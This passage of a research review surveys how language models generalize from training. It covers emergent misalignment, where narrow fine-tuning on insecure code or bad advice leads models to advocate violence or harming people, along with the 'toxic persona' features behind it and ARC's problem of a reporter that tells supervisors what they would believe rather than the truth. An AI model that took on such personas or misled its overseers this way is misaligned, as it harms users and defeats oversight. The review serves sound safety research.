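These defaults can be hard to change. In the task about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers tried to make the instruction-trained version use other features. When they named the labels after the genre of the text, such as government documents or fiction, the share of answers that followed the genre rose from 28.7% to 95.5%. Making the model judge by word overlap was much harder. Telling it to do so lowered the share of answers that followed the overlap from 39.2% to 35.4%. Even when half the examples in the prompt fitted only the overlap rule, the share rose to just 51.9%.

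### The order in which abilities appear

A model can use only the features it has learned to compute, so the order in which it acquires abilities limits which features it can use at each point in training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, propose that this order is similar across all language models and that models learn the parts of a task before the whole. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis because nobody arranges the pretraining text in that order.

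Liu and colleagues tested language models on 53 simple tasks and 38 that combine simple ones. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", and a combined task turns "run" into "RUNNING". The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they tested about 20 checkpoints (saved copies) from the first trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining, and recorded when the model first exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task.

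The models learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to words, then to do tasks that require knowledge, such as translation, and later to do multi-step arithmetic. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, although the model families had trained on different text. A combined task appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3.

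The order also showed in the models' activations. Liu and colleagues averaged the activations a model produced while solving each task and found that tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves. They used these similarities to predict the learning curves of held-out combined tasks, with a mean R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model.

The agreement between models depends on how one defines when an ability appears. When Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the correlations dropped substantially. They attribute this to weak models, which can reach most of their own low maximum early without being able to do the task. The results also concern abilities, not preferences. Warstadt and colleagues' models could compute grammatical features long before they preferred them, so a shared order of abilities does not imply a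 shared order of preferences.

### Learning one rule before another

Developers can also choose the order of the training data. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this order affects how precisely developers can change the model later. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks. Each input contained four strings of five symbols with answers, followed by a fifth string without one. The answer was the first symbol of every string in some inputs and the last symbol in others, and the model had to infer the rule from the four examples.

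In the balanced curriculum, the two tasks were equally common throughout. In the imbalanced one, 90% of the inputs initially required the last symbol, and this share fell gradually to 50%. All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to solve new examples of both tasks. Only 22 of the 100 networks on the balanced curriculum did so, while most of the others memorized their training data.

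Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task and continue doing the other. Networks from the balanced curriculum also began to refuse the task they were supposed to keep doing, particularly early in fine-tuning, while those from the imbalanced curriculum seldom did.

To find out why, the researchers disabled the second layer's attention, which moves information between input positions, in networks not yet fine-tuned for refusal. In the balanced networks, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last. In the imbalanced networks, it fell to 2.1% on the first symbol but stayed at 99.1% on the last. The balanced networks thus used the same components for both tasks, so a change meant for one affected the other. The imbalanced networks had learned the tasks one after the other and used partly separate components.

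The imbalanced curriculum also contained more examples of one task overall, so order was not the only difference. A second experiment kept the total amounts the same across curricula. The networks learned to write short biographies in an artificial language with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The share of biographies that broke the rules stayed at 40% in one curriculum and rose from 5% to 80% in the other. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned all the networks on biographies that followed the rules.

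Afterwards, both groups of networks almost always followed the rules when generating text freely. But when the researchers gave them the start of a sentence to which a rule applied, the networks that had first seen mostly correct biographies assigned less probability to forbidden endings. The order of pretraining therefore had an effect that was not visible in the networks' ordinary output. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far these effects extend to larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

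### Preferences that come and go

Warstadt and colleagues' results suggest that a model's preferences improve steadily as it is trained on more text. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using many checkpoints from two openly released model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). They found that the models switched suddenly back and forth between using shallow patterns and more general rules, even after training on trillions of tokens, a behavior they call mode-hopping.

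One test gives a model a list of arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The final question breaks the pattern. If the last answer in the list was 3 and the next question is 68 − 60, a model that continues the sequence will answer 4 and one that calculates will answer 8. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

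In another test, models had to label statements as true or false. The examples in the prompt were obviously true or obviously false, so a model could label them all correctly by judging how plausible they sounded. The test statements were either common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Accuracy on these also rose and fell during pretraining. In a third test, the prompt contained about 90 unremarkable facts about a historical figure without naming them. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the larger OLMo3 model identified the person about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about that person swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

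Wen and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. The models' scores on ten standard datasets were stable over the same period, so the models were not losing their general abilities. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to right and wrong answers, so they were not an artefact of scoring answers as either correct or incorrect. A single further training step barely changed the results, even with a large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

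These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Warstadt and colleagues measured each model once, at the end of pretraining, and compared amounts of text that differed by a factor of ten or more. Liu and colleagues recorded the first time a model passed a threshold, so a later collapse would not have changed their result. Wen and colleagues agree that larger models and longer pretraining make general rules more common. Their smaller OLMo3 model stayed near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining, while the larger one often succeeded. More pretraining therefore helps on average, but a later checkpoint of the same model may prefer a shallower rule than an earlier one.

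A checkpoint also doesn't have one overall tendency to generalize. In one test, models had to follow examples with reversed labels, such as "negative" for favourable film reviews. Across checkpoints, success on one set of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 with success on another, and almost not at all with success on sorting texts by topic. Paraphrases of the same reviews gave strongly correlated results, so the surface cues in a dataset seem to matter a lot. The correlations were higher for larger models.

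Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity and that the most recent training data determine which prevail. They tested this on the sums by continuing the pretraining of one checkpoint on three selections of text. The model calculated consistently when trained on text that had favoured calculation in the original run, and it continued the sequence when trained on text that had favoured the sequence. With random text, it kept switching between the two. These results support their explanation, but they chose the two non-random selections by their effect on this same test. It is not yet known whether the method can improve generalization more broadly.

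The choice of checkpoint can affect what a model learns afterwards. Wen and colleagues compared two checkpoints of the larger OLMo3 model, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most of their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same additional training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on resisting attacks in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoint of the pretraining run.

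The results also cast doubt on some measures of simplicity. Wen and colleagues tested whether several measures, such as the number of directions in which a model's activations vary, predicted which checkpoints would generalize. When they chose the best layer for each measure, the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers gave about 0.4 when they chose the best layer the same way. Checkpoints that generalized well could have either simple or complex activations. However, these measures describe a model's activations and gradients, whereas Marty and colleagues used the number of examples a network needs to learn a rule to predict which feature it would learn.

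In an earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, Wen and colleagues concluded that simplicity bias is too simple an account of pretraining. They were still optimistic about weak supervision, because a model with a strong tendency to generalize might fit weak labels as people intend. Their prompt tests support this only indirectly, because the general rule fit every example in the prompt, which it would not do if some labels were wrong.

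## When narrow training data call up a broad concept

A model can also generalize much further from its training than anyone intended. In the best-studied case, emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers disagree about the cause, but a leading explanation is that the narrow data activate a broad concept the model already had.

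### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers suggested violence as a way to make quick cash or advocated eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

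A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how well it fits human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a cutoff that excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because these showed interesting behaviour, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

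Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security course. Flawed code alone therefore can't explain the hostile answers. The two insecure-code datasets differed in what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

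The 6,000 examples fit more than one rule. "Put security flaws in code" fits all of them, and so does "harm the user", which also applies to questions about money or boredom. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reach the general solution more easily than one confined to the training subject. The broad rule may have a shorter description length for a pretrained model because it doesn't need a condition limiting it to code.

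### Characters from pretraining

A model that learns to predict text by many kinds of people also learns how those people behave. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the resulting patterns "personas" and says some are helpful and honest while others are careless or misleading. According to the persona hypothesis, fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model more likely to write as a character it had already learned, one that behaves badly on every subject, rather than teaching the model to be malicious.

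Nadaf describes this as an inference about who wrote the text. In an example with invented numbers, a model initially treats a careful programmer as 1,000 times more probable than a malicious one, and the malicious programmer is ten times more likely to write an unannounced security flaw. After three such flaws the two programmers are equally probable, and after six the malicious one is 1,000 times more probable. If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it, so the examples would not change the odds. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't calculate odds explicitly, but the analogy explains why the user's reason for asking could matter so much.

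The same process could help or hurt the supervisor of the mathematical solutions. Labels on short solutions might call up the concept of a careful mathematician, whose standards also apply to long proofs, or the concept of someone who is good at sounding like one.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. If this were the whole explanation, narrow fine-tuning should not misalign a model that never had safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave few misaligned answers at first but many after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, much like the ordinary version.

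### Persona features inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the insecure-code result and found stronger effects from training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

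To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. The search had three steps:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased their activity.
2. They took 1,000 candidates and steered the original model with each, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes.
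3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers without making the text incoherent, and looked up which texts activated them most.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on pretraining passages that quoted morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

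Two further results suggest that the concept was highly salient before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, whose scores contain much less information than written examples. This still caused broad misalignment, and some of the models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. They also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

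Steering with almost any feature might disturb a model enough to produce strange answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) checked this while repeating the analysis on four openly available models. In three of them, it compared features whose descriptions suggested harmful or mocking characters with random features whose activity had also increased. At its best setting, the average random feature produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. In the fourth model, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. The features whose activity had changed most were not the most effective for steering, so the size of a change in the activations is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

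### Was the concept there beforehand?

Wang and colleagues identified the persona features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for the concept in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model that had not been misaligned. The model read identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf took the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects. The directions from different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

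Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model raised the rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it doesn't show that they represent only a malicious character. When Nadaf removed them, the model also stopped learning to give the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked its ability to play any bad character. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The model had also already been trained as an assistant, which could have created or sharpened the directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides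 better evidence that such directions form early. In OLMo-3, directions that could steer the model towards particular personas appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining.

### Predicting which questions go wrong

A misaligned model answers some questions much worse than others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether activations from before fine-tuning could predict this unevenness. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice, sampled at least 50 answers to each test question and averaged their scores for harmlessness. For the prediction they used only the activations that the question had produced in the earlier model. They described question i by 150 numbers, one for each random direction d_j:

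x_ij = (a_i · d_j)²

Here a_i is the activation vector for the question. A linear regression that tends to keep only the useful entries of this vector then predicted the harmlessness score. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on held-out questions. Activations from the purely pretrained model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model.

The result is limited because Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression to scores measured after fine-tuning, so nobody could have used it to forecast the damage before training a misaligned model. Mehri and Schütze's predictor, by contrast, ranked relations by how well a model would generalize, using only a measurement from before fine-tuning. The activations Zhang and colleagues used may also simply reflect what a question is about, and some questions give more opportunity for a harmful answer than others.

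Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the model's activations for each test question overlapped with those for the training questions before fine-tuning, and how similarly both shifted during it. At the last word of the question in a middle layer, the initial overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the training questions' shifts accounted for the test question's shift, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. This fits the idea that a model extends its training to inputs it already represents as similar. But the 84% figure fell to 26% in the final layer, and to between 18% and 25% when they averaged over all the words in a question.

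### How robust the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it was much less common in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds. In Nadaf's much smaller model, using the educational control instead of insecure code didn't lower the rate of misaligned answers, which was 4.5% to 8.0% with the control and 1.8% to 5.2% with insecure code.

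The type of data explains part of the disagreement. Vetter and colleagues used subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security, and found rates of 17% to 35% in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

The timing is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the persona hypothesis. In the cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. One of them had seen about 1,000 examples by then. If a harmful character were the easiest way to fit the data, one might expect it to affect other answers sooner. However, there may have been an earlier effect that wasn't statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that activations can change before behaviour does.

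In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust misalignment and recovery are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice caused broad misalignment. About 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse it, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned a second time. The difference in length therefore explains the apparent immunity, but not the original misalignment. They also failed to reproduce a sudden change in the weights that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment.

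### What the data have in common

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how misalignment spreads using 12 datasets, which combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread easily from one topic to another but less easily from one task to another. For example, a model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine was more likely to tutor badly in sport than to write bad critiques. If one malicious character were responsible for all the misalignment, the topic and form of the training data should have made little difference.

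Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language that had no characters in it. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last or the first step in a sequence, and they arbitrarily called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". Fine-tuning the model on "misaligned" answers for one topic still led it to give such answers on other topics, and the effect spread further for tasks the model had learned well. On the hardest task, the rate of "misaligned" answers on other topics rose from about 7% to 15% as their share in pretraining increased from 32.5% to 100%. The effects of narrow training can therefore spread to other topics without any persona, and pretraining affects how far they spread.

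The form of the text also matters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. So activating a concept isn't enough to make a model's answers depend on it. Zhang and colleagues did cause misalignment with human-written text, using answers from an online chemistry forum. The worst-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the best-rated ones caused some, which is hard to attribute to a malicious author.

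Misaligned models also differ in what they do wrong. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, in eight models after training on each of 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different mixes of these behaviours. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning, besides making a harmful character more likely, damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart.

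There is good evidence that features for harmful characters can control these answers, and that a few thousand narrow examples can make a model use them on unrelated subjects. It is much less clear why this happens in some models and not others, or how much of the spread depends on characters. Domingues and colleagues note that the competing explanations each rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. No one has shown that making a harmful persona less salient, by the working definition, before fine-tuning would make a model generalize more narrowly.

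### Training leaves its subject behind

Fine-tuning also changes what is salient. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the training. For each of the first five positions in a text, the researchers averaged the difference in activations:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

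When they translated this difference into words, it revealed the subject of the training, such as "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice. Adding the difference back to the activations made the model write about its training subject even when asked for something else. With this information, an AI agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only converse with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

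A likely reason is that every training example had the same subject, so a model could fit the data better by representing that subject all the time. The researchers tested this by replacing the activations along δ with those of the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text in all three models and improved predictions of unrelated text in two. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly reduced the traces, and when the amounts were equal, the agents generally failed to identify the subject. Ordinary training as a chat assistant, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

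Fine-tuning can change how salient a feature is, especially if all the labelled examples are alike, so a measurement taken beforehand can become outdated. This also complicates the evidence on personas, most of which comes from models trained on thousands of examples of the same misbehaviour. Harmful characters may be prominent in these models partly because the training data are so uniform.

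## The argument that large models already hold the concepts people intend

If a pretrained model already has the intended concept, a supervisor might need only a few imperfect labels to bring it out. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that can write complicated code and so should also know whether the code does what the user asked. On this view, the labels don't teach the model anything new. They only elicit what it knows. For this to work with the long proofs, four premises must be true:

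1. The model represents the intended concept. Its activations distinguish sound proofs from unsound ones, even when the proofs are too long for the supervisor.
2. This concept is more salient in the model than any rival that fits the labels, such as a confident tone or the supervisor's approval.
3. Fine-tuning makes the model's output depend on the most salient concept that fits.
4. The model's version of the concept still matches what people mean on inputs that nobody can label.

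The argument works only if all four premises hold for the same model and the same concept. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

### Natural abstractions

The structure of the world may lead models to learn the same concepts that people use. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, only a small part of the information about them is relevant far away. For example, a sled has a vast number of atoms, but its position and speed are nearly all one needs to predict when it will reach a distant tree. The second is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries of this information, and that these summaries are the concepts people use.

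*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a concept is sure to translate between two agents that make the same predictions. The paper treats a concept as a latent variable Λ, something an agent infers from what it observes. For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, the conditions are:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
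- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A bent coin approximately meets both conditions. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 tosses, X₂ the next 1,000, and Λ the coin's chance of landing heads. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing about X₂ from X₁, and either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to estimate Λ to within about three percentage points.

The theorem does not show which human concepts meet its conditions, and the soundness of a proof may not meet them. If the parts are the pages of a 40-page proof, soundness fails the redundancy condition, because a gap on page 31 leaves the other 39 pages unchanged. Confidence of tone comes closer to meeting this condition, since a reader can judge it from almost any page. Soundness might still be natural relative to other parts of the world, such as the verdicts of several independent checkers. But a theory of natural concepts can favour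 a rival concept, such as confidence of tone, as easily as the intended one.

Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that minds share one set of concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators track an imagined third island against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding what they meant, even though both groups had the same kind of brain. One commenter separated the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that there is only one useful set. That commenter was still optimistic, because training a model to predict English captions should push it toward the concepts that English speakers use.

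That is a good reply for language models, and it doesn't depend on nature favouring any concepts. But it supports only the premise that the model represents the intended concept. A model that learns to predict what people write also learns what they believe and what they would approve of, so the same training teaches it these rival concepts too.

### Convergence between models

If models trained in different ways end up with similar representations, the most likely cause might be the world they all describe. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested this with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. An image model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For every picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest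 neighbours of each and counted how many the two lists had in common.

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with image models. The overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real disagreement.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some learners represent two observations a and b as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Up to a constant, such a learner ends up with

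similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one caption. The pictures of two events then occur together as often as their captions do, so a learner trained on the pictures and one trained on the captions arrive at the same similarities. If two events coincide four times as often as chance predicts, both learners assign them a similarity of log 4. Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to express in a picture. They also warn that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

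*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but other work from the same year disputes how much of that evidence remains under better measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider models have more dimensions in which accidental resemblances can arise, and deeper models have more layers to compare, which makes a close match more likely when researchers report the best-matching pair of layers, as they usually do.

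To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. When they applied this correction to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in two models at once, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

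*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then tested neighbour overlap with far more candidates. The overlap between an image model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 candidates and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another car, but in a large one the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The two models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Recent language models also did not continue the earlier trend when Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

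In the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagree partly because they use criteria of different strength. Correcting for the choice of layers can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features separately. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question. They also point out that adding candidates while still counting ten neighbours makes the test finer, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found.

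Fine detail matters for the mathematical solutions. A sound forty-page proof and a copy with one false step are nearly the same text, so two models could agree on almost every broad category of document even if neither could tell the two proofs apart. Language models do agree in detail. In Koepke and colleagues' experiments, six models ordered the similarities between captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But these models learned from similar human text, and similar architectures also make models look alike. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models resembled each other mainly in how they processed their input, and most of all on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

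Agreement between models also does not establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose the same activation is high in every model for sound proofs and for flawed proofs that would convince an expert. The activation could represent soundness and misrepresent the flawed proofs, or it could represent "sound or convincing" and be correct in both cases. Comparing the models can't show which it represents, because they all have the same activation.

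Researchers can test more directly whether a model represents soundness by probing it on proofs they already know to be sound or unsound. For proofs that nobody can check, they have to infer this from what the model can do.

### The translator and the human simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made such an inference in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, tampered cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and the model, which ARC calls the predictor, can correctly predict what the cameras will show only if it accounts for the tampering. This is a strong reason to think the model represents the tampering, but the reasoning applies only to facts that affect the model's predictions. The model might not represent a flaw that never influences any text it has to predict.

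The harder question is whether training would make the model report such a fact. ARC imagines giving the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Training could turn the reporter into either the direct translator or the human simulator. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The simulator uses only the predicted video to infer what a viewer would believe.

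The translator only has to locate a few concepts, but it may get longer as the predictor becomes larger and less like a human mind. If the predictor describes a room as fields and particles, for example, the translator would need many steps to work out how many people are in it. The simulator seems more complex because it needs a model of how people reason, but its length depends only on the human being simulated, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. The simulator could therefore become the simpler of the two as models grow, even while their knowledge improves.

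Better labels help, but they don't remove the problem. ARC considers letting the person who planned the tampering supply the label. For proofs, an author would hide an error on page 31 and mark the proof as wrong, although other readers would accept it. A reporter that simulates an ordinary reader would then fail to match the author's label, but one that simulates an extremely careful reader, who looks for every error a human author could think of, would match it. This second reporter would still miss errors that no human could understand.

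ARC therefore looked for penalties that would make training prefer the translator even when both reporters fit every label. For each penalty, ARC also described a case in which it would fail.

| What training would penalise | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex still |
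| Computation time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | The human reasoning needed for the training cases may be quick to simulate |
| Use of the predictor's last steps | The simulator needs the finished video | The reporter may foresee what people will believe before the video is finished |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so almost any predictor will do | A simulator can check for its own predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
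| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator considers each case separately | A simulator can learn to look consistent |

The third failure is the least obvious. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter can avoid the penalty by answering early, as soon as it finds proof either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Such a reporter will report that the diamond is safe even if the robber then steals it.

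The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a later idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can satisfy this too, by using that state as a random seed to choose among the stories consistent with the video.

These counterexamples show only that each penalty can fail. ARC rejected any method for which it could describe a single plausible failure, because it wanted a method that would work however a model developed. ARC thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator. It also thought that penalties on computation time and inconsistency might still work in some form. Christiano put the chance of a solution for the worst case at about 50%.

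A language model may need little extra training to simulate its supervisor, because pretraining has already taught it to predict what people say. The best reply is that pretraining teaches it to predict many people who disagree with one another. To imitate one supervisor, the model must also learn which person to imitate, whereas correctness might be a single concept that helps it predict all the competent people. Neither argument shows whether imitating the supervisor or answering correctly would take less extra training.

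Experiments can measure how salient truth is in existing models compared with alternatives, such as what a human supervisor would say, but the results may not carry over to later models. Burns and colleagues note that their strong models may not have already had features for predicting a small model's mistakes, while future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour. Their experiments may therefore underestimate how easily a model learns to imitate a human supervisor. Knowledge beyond human ability might also be harder to elicit, because the pretraining text may not contain it.

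### The most salient rule and the best-fitting rule

Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the labels, whichever concept it uses. When the supervisor makes mistakes, what the supervisor would approve fits the labels better than what is correct, even if correctness is the more salient concept.

The message-length account of Marty and colleagues shows how the two can compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model needs 1,000 more bits to state "what this supervisor would approve" than to state "correct". Suppose also that 5% of the labels are wrong, and that the approval rule predicts all of these mistakes. The correctness rule then needs 0.286 extra bits per label, so the approval rule gives the shorter total message after about 3,500 labels. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, this takes about 12,400 labels. A supervisor's random mistakes don't affect the comparison,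 because neither rule can predict them.

ARC similarly estimates that if a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn honest answers, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. To reduce errors, ARC suggests penalising an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. It also suggests using an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. The supervisor could then leave a doubtful solution unlabelled instead of guessing.

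A commenter on *Article Review* objects to predicting a model's behaviour from fit alone, because training strengthens the computations that produced rewarded answers rather than searching all possible models for the one that earns the most reward. If a model starts out judging correctness, most labels will strengthen that computation, and a few wrong labels may not be enough to replace it.

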